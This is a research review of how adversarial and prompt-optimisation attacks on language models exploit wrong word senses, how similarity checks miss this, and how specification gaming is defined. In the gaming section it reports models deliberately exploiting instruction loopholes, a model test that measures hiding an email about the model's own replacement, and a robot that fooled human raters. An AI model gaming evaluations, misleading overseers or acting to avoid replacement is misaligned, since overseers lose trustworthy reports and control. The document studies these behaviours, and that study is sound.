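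WordNet, a database of English words, gives each sense of a word its own set of synonyms, and PWWS pools these sets. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that contains the sentence "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only synonym WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and the synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". The pooled list contains all three words, so PWWS can produce "I highly urge it".

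Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens in an existing collection of PWWS attacks on a version of BERT that sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. PWWS had a reported success rate of 57.25%, and the successful attacks produced 4,140 altered texts with 26,600 replaced words. Chiang and Lee used an automatic tool to assign a sense to each original word, then looked up whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements were, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense and about 3.8% were other forms of the original word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

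An appendix gives slightly different figures for the same 26,600 words, with 16.2% matching the original sense and 73.2% coming from a different one. By either count, about three quarters of the replacements had the wrong sense. Altered texts contained more than six replacements on average, so nearly all the texts probably had at least one with the wrong sense.

In one story, PWWS changed the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each new word is a synonym of the old one in some sense. To win can be to profit, to grant a point is to yield it, and a person's field of study is their bailiwick. PWWS also changed "A company" to "amp company", apparently because A is the symbol for the ampere. "Profits" and "yield" are common in financial news, so a classifier would have some reason to move this story to the business category.

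Wrong senses may not be the only reason PWWS succeeded. Hauser and colleagues found that the words PWWS replaced in this kind of news story appeared a median of 889 times in the classifier's training data, while the replacements appeared a median of 24 times. A classifier may handle "bailiwick" badly simply because the word was rare in its training data. The counts therefore don't show how many attacks would have failed if PWWS had used only synonyms of the right sense.

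When Chiang and Lee checked TextFooler's replacements in the same way, only 3.3% were synonyms of another sense, and 90.9% were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. In one story, "Singapore" became "Malaysia". TextFooler picks words that are close in an embedding space, and these seem to be related to the original but are often not synonyms of it in any sense.

### How reliable the 75% figure is

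Chiang and Lee assigned senses with NLTK, a widely used software library, and no person checked the assignments. NLTK's standard method picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence, which is crude by current standards. WordNet also splits words into very fine senses, so two of them may be almost the same in practice. For example, "I highly advocate it" counts as a mismatch but still praises the film.

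To estimate roughly how much the tool's errors could matter, suppose that it chose the right sense only half the time and that its wrong choices never fit the replacement. It would then have detected only half of the replacements that truly matched, so the true share would be about 40% rather than the measured 20%. If some of its wrong choices did fit by luck, the true share would be lower than 40%. Most of the replacements would therefore have the wrong sense even if the tool were this inaccurate, provided that it was about equally accurate for matched and mismatched replacements.

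This calculation doesn't allow for mismatches that are harmless because the two senses are so close. To find out how common those are, researchers have to ask people whether the replacement changed the meaning.

### What readers made of the altered texts

Hauser and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of original and replacement words from each attack, and asked whether such a replacement generally preserves meaning. They also showed 100 other replacements with the surrounding words. On a scale from 1 to 7, PWWS's replacements averaged 3.83 in isolation but only 2.70 in context. The fall for TextFooler was much smaller, from 3.88 to 3.47, and the scores for the two attacks that use BERT's predictions rose slightly. One would expect this if PWWS often picks a synonym of the wrong sense, because "recommend" and "urge" look like reasonable synonyms until one sees the film review. The two sets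 of pairs were different samples, so part of the fall could be due to chance.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and described it as preserving the meaning of the text. Later studies contradict this. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of the original passage. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. The table gives the average ratings for meaning, with each rating rescaled in brackets from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible).

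| Study | Scale | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Not tested | 3.28 (57) |
| Hauser and colleagues, in context | 1 to 7 | 2.70 (28) | 3.47 (41) |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 1 to 4 | 2.09 (36) | 2.47 (49) |

The rescaled figures are only roughly comparable because the scales have different labels, but no study found that people generally agreed the meaning was intact. The disagreement with earlier claims probably comes partly from the question people were asked. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two passages "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning.

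Hauser and colleagues also estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks were invalid, but this figure depends heavily on how they defined validity. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it had an average rating of at least 5 out of 7, and they assumed that whether one replacement reached that threshold didn't depend on the others. If a share q of all replacements reaches the threshold, an attack with n replacements is then valid with probability qⁿ. For PWWS, q was about 13%, so an attack with two replacements would be valid 1.7% of the time. If good replacements tend to occur in the same texts, the true share could be closer to 13%. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to overstate the share of valid attacks than to understate it, since several changes that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together.

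The attacks look better when judged by whether people would still give the text the same label. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people correctly identified film and service reviews as positive or negative for 74.8% of texts altered by PWWS and 88.8% of unaltered texts, where guessing would give 50%. *Double Perturbation*, a 2021 study of a different synonym attack, reports similar figures. People kept the same sentiment label for 85% of original texts after a synonym substitution, and for 71% of texts that the attack had already altered.

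These results are compatible because changing a text's meaning doesn't always change its label. "I highly urge it" is an odd thing to write about a film, but most people would still take it as praise, so a classifier that called it negative would be wrong. Such attacks can reveal real errors in a sentiment classifier, but they don't establish the usual claim that the classifier gives different answers to texts with the same meaning. We may also learn little from them about texts that people write, since readers thought a computer had altered 65.5% of the PWWS texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

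### Why similarity scores miss the wrong sense

PWWS has no check on meaning. Adding the word-similarity check that other attacks use would not be enough to prevent substitutions of the wrong sense, because a counter-fitted embedding gives each word a single vector. The similarity between "recommend" and "urge" is therefore the same in a film review and in travel advice, so no threshold can reject "urge" in the first and accept it in the second.

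Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms of the right sense from other replacements. At each possible threshold, they calculated precision (the share of accepted words that were synonyms of the right sense) and recall (the share of those synonyms that were accepted). The area under the precision-recall curve would be 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for a random one. It was 0.980 when the other replacements were antonyms and at least 0.900 when they were random words, but only 0.627 when they were synonyms of another sense. It fell to 0.433 when they were other forms of the same word, so "recommends" tends to score as more similar to "recommend" than a true synonym does.

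Sentence embeddings do take context into account, so they could in principle do better. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each text and compared the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. On average, synonyms of the right and wrong senses left the text equally similar to the original, and antonyms gave almost the same scores. Even random common words usually left the similarity above about 0.80, while the attacks often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Stronger sentence encoders available at the time also failed to separate the senses. The two texts share most of their words, and these encoders had little training in telling such texts apart.

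Stricter thresholds improve the texts. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's threshold for word similarity to 0.9 and for sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The average rating for preserving meaning rose to about 4 out of 5. But the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset, because most of the original successes had depended on loose constraints.

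Even so, the stricter attack rarely used true synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined its replacements in news stories and found that 43% were other forms of the same word, such as "marketed" for "market". Only 4.3% were synonyms of the right sense, and 9.6% were synonyms of a different sense. Morris and colleagues had reported no new grammatical errors, but they counted errors with the same checker that the attack had to satisfy. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, that checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. An optimiser that has to pass a checker will tend to find the errors the checker misses, so running the checker again afterwards provides no independent evidence.

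### Newer embedding models

Embedding models have improved a great deal since 2022, but they still have trouble when two texts share most of their words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Qwen3-Embedding-8B with groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passed if the original and paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, but they often failed when it changed an attribute such as colour or size, or a relation such as who did what to whom. These changes pose a similar problem to wrong-sense synonyms, because a small edit changes the meaning.

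Some new tests can't show whether a measure detects wrong senses, because their synonyms are unreliable. In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) replaced words in 500 passages with either synonyms or random words. Cosine similarity between averaged language-model embeddings barely distinguished the two kinds of replacement, and their new measure did much better. But in their example of a synonym replacement, "good relations with the business community" becomes "right relations". "Good" can mean "right" in "a good moment to leave", but not here. A measure that separates "right" from a random word such as "than" may still accept a synonym of the wrong sense.

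This may be difficult partly because models represent the spelling of a word more strongly than its sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that a shared word form made the activity inside language models more alike than a shared meaning did. Models can also rely on the topic of a sentence and neglect the word itself. In *LANE*, de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025) marked one word in a sentence to tell an encoder which word to represent, and found that the embedding stayed nearly the same whichever word they marked. They then trained encoders to give the same sentence different embeddings when the marked word changed, which improved the encoders' results on word sense disambiguation tests.

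A language model's predictions may be a better guide to a word's sense than its embeddings. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares how three models process words such as "bank" in two different contexts. The internal vectors for the word differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones, but the models' next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. When Scott and colleagues moved a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, the predictions changed to suit the sentence it came from. The vector therefore still carried the distinction between the two contexts, which cosine similarity had understated.

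This suggests checking a replacement by comparing what the model predicts next before and after the swap. Scott and colleagues didn't test synonym swaps, though, and they used only pairs of sentences for which the model's predictions already differed. A swap can also change the predictions without changing the sense, since a more formal synonym can lead the model to predict more formal text.

### Checks in recent attacks

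Many recent papers still use the older methods. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) takes synonyms from WordNet in much the same way as PWWS. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that combine images and text, selects words by their similarity in counter-fitted embeddings. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, treats a similarity score of about 0.98 as evidence that TextFooler and BERT-Attack preserve meaning. But BERT-Attack changed only about 14% of the text, so a high score would be likely even if every replacement were wrong. Hauser and colleagues showed people BERT-Attack's replacements in context, and the average rating was 2.55 out of 7.

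The same assumption affects defences. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and aims to guarantee that no combination of these substitutions changes the classifier's answer. If some of these neighbours change the meaning of the text, and so the correct answer, the guarantee would still require the classifier to give its original answer.

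Other researchers now ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. If "same" and "different" were equally common answers, the judge would have agreed with each person on about 83% of the examples. The comparison groups all changes of meaning together, so it doesn't show how well the judge detects a synonym of the wrong sense.

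Even if a judge is usually right, a large share of the attacks it accepts can have changed the text's meaning, because changing the meaning is an easy way to change a model's answer. Suppose a program tries 200 rewrites that keep the meaning and 200 that change it. The model's answer changes for 10 of the first group and 100 of the second. If the judge is right 90% of the time for both groups, it accepts 9 of the 10 rewrites that keep the meaning and 10 of the 100 that change it. More than half of the 19 reported successes would then have changed the meaning.

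## Which edits count as gaming, and how to classify them

When EPO used "shingles" to make "rash" more probable, it did what its score rewarded. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score was for. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function and the model's developers or users did not intend it. The shingles edit meets both conditions. But the definition doesn't settle what a researcher may conclude from the high score, and that conclusion matters more for evaluations than whether the edit is called gaming.

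### The argument

The case against counting wrong-sense successes has three premises.

1. The evaluator meant the word in one particular sense.
2. The score does not depend on the sense.
3. The edit raised the score mainly through another sense.

It follows that the success is not evidence of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a researcher is looking for edits that give the model a reason to expect a hasty plan. If, to use invented figures, 80% of such edits push "rash" past some threshold and only 5% of other edits do, passing the threshold is strong evidence that an edit is the right kind, because the right kind is 16 times as likely to pass. If the optimiser can also use the medical sense of "rash", perhaps 40% of the other edits pass, and the ratio falls to 2. Once the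 researcher learns that a particular edit worked through the medical sense, the fact that it passed is little or no evidence that it gives the model a reason to expect a hasty plan.

The mistake could distort tests for biased completions, which make up 39 of the 100 stories in ContextBench. In one story, a woman wears a hijab to a job interview, and the interviewer finds her appearance either "apt" or "odd". An edit that made "odd" more likely by mentioning odd-numbered tickets would not be evidence of prejudice, but it could produce the same logit difference as an edit that did reveal prejudice.

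### Whether the evaluator meant one sense

In some tasks only the string matters, so an optimiser cannot use the wrong sense of a word. Graham and colleagues used "flower" as the password in one of their hidden-trigger tasks, and a prompt about a garden and a prompt about a talent that begins to flower both contain it. Someone could object that the story task is the same. Its score doesn't define "rash", so any way of getting the word might seem legitimate.

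In the stories, however, the surrounding text makes the meaning of "rash" clear. "Rash" and "sound" are the two possible verdicts on a healthcare plan. "Sound" is also ambiguous, but the two are opposites only if "rash" means hasty and "sound" means well judged. Graham and colleagues also require the target word to be a plausible continuation of the edited story, and a skin complaint is not a plausible verdict on a plan.

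The same edit can still be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. This is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a way to reach the stated goal, but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. Similarly, a researcher who only wants to know whether EPO searches better than GCG could reasonably count the shingles edit as a success.

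Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the surprising move that helped AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They write that there is no objective way to tell undesirable solutions from desirable ones. Telling them apart is usually easier with word senses, because an evaluator can write down the intended sense before the search begins.

### Whether the score ignores the sense

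The model may represent the second sense. If "shingles" made it represent a skin complaint, then that sense raised the logit of "rash", and the score seems to depend on it.

But a sense can affect a score without the score showing which sense it was. The probability of "bat" is a total over its senses, and in the story of Sam's loft it was 0.10 for both the droppings and the stumps. Even if the model represented the two senses in rich detail, the score would still use only the total. Looking inside the model for that detail could help a researcher, but it would be a different measurement.

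The premise fails when the output distinguishes the word's senses, as a German translation or a picture does. Grammar can also partly distinguish them, since only the adjective "rash" fits after "found it to be".

### How much of the gain came from another sense

"Mainly" needs a definition. Using the earlier split of a word's probability into senses, we can write the share of the gain that came from other senses as

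share = ΔP_other / (ΔP_intended + ΔP_other),

where each ΔP is the change in the part of the target's probability that belongs to those senses. For the droppings in Sam's loft, this is 0.078/0.080, or 97.5%. For the stumps and pads, it is zero. The share can exceed 100% if an edit makes the intended sense less probable while raising the other one.

More than half is a natural reading of "mainly", but any cut-off is a convention. If the evaluation only records passes and failures, a better test is whether the edit would still have passed without the gain from the other sense. With a pass mark of 0.05, the droppings edit passes at 0.10, but it would fail at 0.022 without the gain from the animal sense.

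A researcher can only estimate these quantities, for instance by comparing matched edits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use matched comparisons for a similar problem. In one of their tests, a model acts as an email assistant and screens a user's emails. One email recommends replacing either this assistant or a different one used for Slack. The gaming rate is how much more often the model hides the email about its own replacement than the one about the Slack assistant. A single hidden email would be weak evidence of gaming, since the model might have found it unimportant, but a consistent difference between the two conditions is hard to explain without gaming.

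The third premise is the least certain for the shingles edit. If most of the gain came from deleting the original sentence, or from a loose association with the string "rash", the edit was not a wrong-sense exploit. The researcher should discard it either way, because it gives no reason to expect a hasty plan. But the cause affects the choice of remedy, since a check on word senses would not catch an edit that worked by deleting a sentence.

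### When the shortcut is the finding

Shortcuts can be informative about a model here too, as they are in the feature tasks. For example, the shingles edit might show that medical words raise the probability of "rash" even where the grammar rules out the skin complaint.

This is consistent with the argument, because the same result can be evidence for one claim and not for another. The researcher has to report it under the claim it supports. It would be a mistake to count the shingles edit among the stories in which the optimiser found a reason to expect the target word. Choosing the claim after seeing the edit is also risky, because an optimiser tries thousands of prompts and some will suggest a surprising pattern by chance. A discovery made this way needs to be tested on new examples.

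### Gaming without intentions

EPO's edits can count as gaming even though EPO doesn't understand the word "rash" or intend to deceive anyone. In the definitions given by Krakovna and colleagues and by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the only intentions that matter are those of the people who set the task, so "gaming" describes a mismatch between a score and its purpose, whatever caused the mismatch.

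Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, list four abilities needed to exploit a loophole deliberately: representing one's own goal, inferring the other person's, seeing that the two conflict, and noticing that the instruction is ambiguous. In one experiment, they told models to keep as many of their objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

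In another experiment, Choi and colleagues gave models tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which a reader can group in two ways. They presented each rule twice, with the tax rates swapped. A model that always grouped the words the same way would gain in one version and lose in the other. Only a model that changed its reading to suit its goal would do well in both, and some of the stronger models tended to do this.

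These models are now old, and the experiments did not use words with several dictionary senses. Choi and colleagues also gave the models the conflicting goal. The results still suggest that a language model acting as an optimiser could knowingly choose the wrong sense. The models that exploited loopholes often discussed the ambiguity in their written reasoning, which a monitor could read, but EPO's search leaves no such record.

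### Four questions about an exploit

The following classification is a new synthesis of the cases described so far, not an established scheme. It uses four questions.

- Where is the ambiguous word? It can be the target output, an input word that the edit leaves alone, a word that the edit replaces, or part of the label or rubric used for scoring.
- How are the senses related? They can be unrelated (homonymy) or related (polysemy), or there may be no second sense at all but only an association.
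- What does the work? It can be a prime elsewhere in the text or a direct replacement of the word.
- Where is the error? It can be in the model's reading, in the automatic metric, or in a human reader's understanding.

| Case | Ambiguous word | Relation | What does the work | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rash", after "shingles" | Target output | Homonymy | Prime | Metric, perhaps also model |
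| "Bugs", after "nasty" | Untouched input word | Polysemy, distant senses | Prime | Model |
| "Bat", with "and a ball" | Untouched input word | Homonymy | Prime | Metric |
| "Urge" for "recommend" | Replaced word | Polysemy | Replacement | Metric, sometimes also model |
| "Yellow" and the school bus driver | None | Association only | Prime | Model |

Some of these entries are debatable. The "error" sense of "bug" probably grew out of the insect sense, which makes the word historically polysemous, but many speakers may no longer feel the connection. For "urge", the metric is wrong if it treats the new sentence as a paraphrase, and the classifier is also wrong if it then calls a favourable film review negative.

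The "bugs" and "bat" cases involve the same kind of ambiguous word and the same mechanism, but they call for different responses. The translation system has a fault for its developers to fix, whereas retraining the image generator to draw the animal for "a bat and a ball" would make the generator worse.

"Yellow" belongs in the table because an association can raise a score in the same way as a second sense, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone. It is not a wrong-sense exploit, because the word keeps its meaning and no optimiser chose it. Associations can also work through replacement, as when TextFooler changed "Singapore" to "Malaysia". The two words are related, but neither is a sense of the other.

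### Hard cases

Inserting the target word is gaming, but it usually doesn't exploit the word's different senses. A model becomes more likely to write "rash" after seeing "rash", whatever the word meant the first time. Even GPT-4o, which was able to write a proper edit, inserted the target word in one of the stories that Graham and colleagues inspected. The categories can overlap. "He had a rash at the time" repeats the target and brings in the medical sense, and only further tests could show which contributed more.

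Adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm is a weaker case of gaming. Every word keeps its intended sense, and a human reader would also start to expect bad news. The edit arguably meets the task's rule that the target must be plausible, but it doesn't explain why the house is vulnerable. It is a good result for someone studying how conjunctions affect predictions, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which facts make a model expect a burglary.

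A pun can support both senses of an ambiguous word such as "rash". Suppose the editable sentence becomes "He had drafted it in one feverish, itchy weekend". The single weekend suggests haste, and the itching suggests a skin complaint. If each sense supplied half of the gain, the edit would be partial evidence, and the evaluator could credit it with the half that came from haste. This split is approximate, because a reader who enjoys the pun takes "rash" in both senses at once.

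A vague word has borderline cases that an optimiser can exploit, even if the word has only one sense. In the story of Max's hike, adding a blister on his heel might make "injured" more probable, but the third premise would be false. Whether the edit counts as gaming depends on how serious an injury the evaluator had in mind. The task needs to specify this, and a list of dictionary senses would not help.

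### Prompts that only look unrelated

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that avoid the subject of the task. They had a language model write instructions about lanterns, scrolls or bells, rejected any that contained forbidden words such as "number" or "calculate", and kept those that gave the best results. With these prompts, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, an optimiser that is allowed to refer to the task. If the aim is correct answers to new questions, this is not gaming, because more of the answers are correct. The only mistake would be to infer that the subject of the prompts, such as lanterns, is related to mathematics.

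Batorski and colleagues also tried to steer models towards particular kinds of answer. One prompt, meant to produce even numbers, asked for an ending with "the stability of a matched pair". Another, meant to produce prime numbers, asked for a result that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to a definition of a prime number even though it contains neither "prime" nor "number". They describe such prompts as unrelated to the task, partly because embeddings of their performance-raising prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as random text was. But word filters and similarity scores are not good tests for a metaphor. A check that compares strings can miss the prompt for primes, which expresses much of the meaning of "prime" in other words, as well as wrong-sense exploits, which keep a word but change its meaning.

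The prime-number prompt may not have worked, though. All four models gave prime answers between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time. One would expect such similar figures if the prompts had almost no effect and about 15% of the correct answers happened to be prime. When told directly to give a prime number, the largest model did so 65.7% of the time. The results for even numbers, between 69% and 75%, also need to be compared with the share of correct answers that are even.

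### Unintelligible prompts that work like readable ones

Nonsense alone doesn't make an edit gaming. EPO's sentence about shingles is close to nonsense, but so are the "evil twins" that *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) describes, which are garbled prompts that make a model respond much as it does to readable ones.

To find one, Melamed and colleagues give the model a readable prompt p* and collect 100 responses, d_1 to d_n. They then use GCG to search for a prompt p that makes those same responses as probable as possible. The remaining difference between the two prompts is

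d(p*, p) = (1/n) Σ_i [log P(d_i | p*) − log P(d_i | p)],

an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two prompts lead to identical distributions of responses.

One of the readable prompts was "Describe the star formation process". Its twin includes "of stars" and the misspelling "efect" but is mostly broken syllables, and its divergence was 4.4. GPT-4 read the 100 responses and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. So a typical response was about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's guess. These factors are large because they build up over all the tokens in a response. GPT-4's question is much closer in meaning to the original than the twin is, but it probably produces answers with a different opening or layout.

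A twin is not a wrong-sense exploit, because its score depends on which sense the model uses. "Stars" can also mean celebrities, but a prompt that led the model to write about film actors would make 100 passages on star formation very improbable. The score is still a text-level objective, computed entirely from token probabilities. It separates the senses because it covers whole passages, whereas the story task scores a single word. The twin is not an example of gaming either, because Melamed and colleagues wanted a prompt that produces the same behaviour, and that is what they measured. If they had wanted a readable explanation of the responses, the twin would have failed because people can't read it. A fluency penalty would then have been a sensible remedy, although the version without the penalty was closer to the original prompt in 70% of comparisons.

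The twins also transferred well between models. Melamed and colleagues found 100 twins using one model, tested them on 14 models, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. On 13 of the 14, more than half of the twins got the top rating. By contrast, the adjectives that misled translation systems rarely worked on a second system. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that twins carry information that many models can use.

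People can see some of that information. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed 208 machine-made prompts of ten tokens each and could shorten 73% of them without changing the model's continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords that only a few related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. One prompt that made a model write "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they". The first two words are clues to the intended topic, so even if such a prompt works partly by association, the association is with the right subject.

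Melamed and colleagues concluded that twins depend on all their tokens, because replacing any single one with a marker for an unknown word usually changed the responses. But the marker may itself be disruptive. Rakotonirina and colleagues removed the superfluous tokens, then tried 10,000 ordinary replacements in each remaining position. For 76% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged.

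Keywords only partly explain how models understand garbled text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings from which models could reconstruct an original sentence, then asked questions about the content. The sentences described invented things, so the models could not answer from memory. Five models not used in the search answered 98% of the questions correctly from the original text and 80% from the garbled version. They answered 54% correctly from the original words in random order with extra symbols, so keywords alone were enough for about half of the questions. On simple arithmetic problems, they scored 88% with the original text, 54% with the garbled version and 27% with the shuffled words.

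A model may respond similarly to machine-made and human-written prompts while processing them differently. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that the two kinds of prompt activate different units in the network. An evil twin is therefore good evidence of how a model will respond, but weaker evidence of why it responds that way.

### Which combinations have evidence

The four questions allow 72 combinations of answers, but the known cases cover only a few. The table groups these cases by where the ambiguous word appears and where the error is.

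| Ambiguous word | Error in the model | Error in the metric | Error in the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target output | Unclear ("rash") | "Rash", one clear example | Only possible |
| Untouched input word | "Bugs", thousands of tests | "Bat", a few examples | Only possible |
| Replaced word | Likely, but not counted separately | "Urge", thousands of replacements | Only possible |
| Label or rubric | Only possible | Only possible | Only possible |

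The evidence is strongest for translation and for replaced words, where most of PWWS's synonyms had the wrong sense. The target-word case bears most directly on prompt optimisers, but it rests on a handful of edits that researchers found by hand. None of the cases with a prime involves two closely related senses, such as "newspaper" meaning the object or the company. Such cases would be the hardest to notice, so their absence doesn't show that they are rare.

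No experiment described so far used an optimiser to make people take a word in the wrong sense. A single word can mislead people, as when readers briefly took a dentist's "crown" for a king's, but psychologists chose that word. An optimiser scored by human ratings would have an incentive to search for such words. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned from human feedback to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. An optimiser might exploit evaluators' reading of a sentence as that robot exploited their view of the scene.

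An ambiguous word in a rubric could affect every score that depends on it. If a rubric asks for a "critical" response, its author may want careful analysis, while a model applying the rubric may reward fault-finding. The nearest real example is the Lego robot. When Krakovna and colleagues discussed it on the forum LessWrong, one commenter had at first taken "the bottom" of the block to mean whichever face was lowest. A reward based on that meaning would not have risen when the robot turned the block over, because one face would still have been on the table. The actual reward followed one fixed face, so the robot could raise it by turning the block over.

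## Checking that the intended sense was reached

The obvious way to check whether an edit worked through the wrong sense of a word is word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the word's sense in context from a list. Language models now do this very well on ordinary text, but they are less reliable with rare senses and misleading keywords, which an optimiser is likely to produce.

### Choosing from a list of senses

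*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. In the main version of the test, the model received the sentence, some of the surrounding text and a numbered list of WordNet senses, and answered with a number. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right 95.6% of the time, and the best models from Anthropic and Google were within a point of it. Always choosing the first sense on the list, which WordNet orders by frequency, would give 61.6%. When the researchers shuffled the lists, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.23 points on average, so the models weren't relying on the order.

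Choosing a meaning from a list is easier than working it out unaided, so 95.6% is an upper bound on how well the model could do without the list. This matters less when checking prompts, because an evaluator who knows the target word can supply the list.

The 95.6% also depends on the answer key. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original labels from earlier datasets. Other researchers had already corrected many of those labels, and Philippov and colleagues corrected more. They selected 363 items where most of their GPT-5.5 runs differed from the label and gave them to three lexicographers, who didn't know which sense was the existing label. The lexicographers' choices changed 211 labels and led to the removal of 56 items. Nobody reviewed the items where GPT-5.5's answer matched a wrong label, so the 95.6% may be too high. The effect is probably small, because Anthropic's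 Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were selected, gained almost as much from the new labels.

The lexicographers often disagreed with each other on these hard items. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.537. For example, they split two to one between WordNet's general and legal senses of "evidence" in a sentence about there being no evidence that passion had driven a jury.

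Much of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers merged closely related senses. The three experts then agreed on 63.1% of the items, and kappa rose to 0.740. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 87.0% on the 307 hard items that stayed in the test, and reached 98.7% on the full test. Merging senses can only turn wrong answers into right ones, so some improvement is inevitable. But merging senses at random into groups of the same sizes raised the leading models' accuracy on the hard items by only 9 to 10 points, about half the gain from merging related senses.

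An evaluator can make a sense check more reliable by separating only the senses that matter for the task. For "rash", two senses are enough, one for acting too quickly and one for the skin complaint. This works less well for polysemous words, because experts may not be able to draw the relevant distinction consistently.

### Rare senses

Most words in ordinary text have one of their common senses, so a model can do well on a standard test while handling rare senses badly. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 370 examples with rare or specialised senses, and it scored 76.8 out of 100. The score rose to 86.0 when other models first searched the web for two example sentences for each plausible sense, so that GPT-4o saw as much evidence for the rare senses as for the common ones. On another set of 476 cases that earlier leading systems had failed, the paper's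 best score was 67.0. The best models that Philippov and colleagues tested are much newer than GPT-4o and would probably do better.

Training a small model to check word senses can make it worse at recognising rare ones. When Sumanathilaka and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on general collections of labelled text, its score on a standard test rose from 72.8 to 76.2, but its score on rare senses fell from 62.9 to 29.9. The model had apparently learned to favour common senses.

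A judge that favours common senses will miss exploits that use a rare sense if the evaluator intended the common one. If the evaluator intended the rare sense, the judge will reject good edits.

### Rating senses in short stories

A story may leave two senses of a word open, in which case no single answer is right. In *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) built a dataset of such stories. In one, Alice and Jeremy grow exotic fruit, are running out of it, and go out "for a date". They go to a supermarket in one ending and to a restaurant in another.

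Crowdworkers wrote the ambiguous sentences and the endings, and GPT-4o wrote three opening sentences for each story. Other people then rated how plausible one sense was in one version of the story, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (certain). The dataset has 3,798 combinations of story and sense, each with at least five ratings. Changing the ending shifted a sense's mean rating by an average of 1.18 points.

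AmbiStory became Task 5 of SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems. According to the task page, ambiguity, missing information and personal opinion can all affect which senses people find plausible. Systems had to predict the average human rating. The organisers scored them by rank correlation and by "accuracy", the share of predictions within one standard deviation of the average rating (or within one point, if the standard deviation was less than one). This accuracy measure is lenient, as the first row of the table shows.

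| Method | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 4 | None | 0.56 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Small fine-tuned model (Qwen 4B) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
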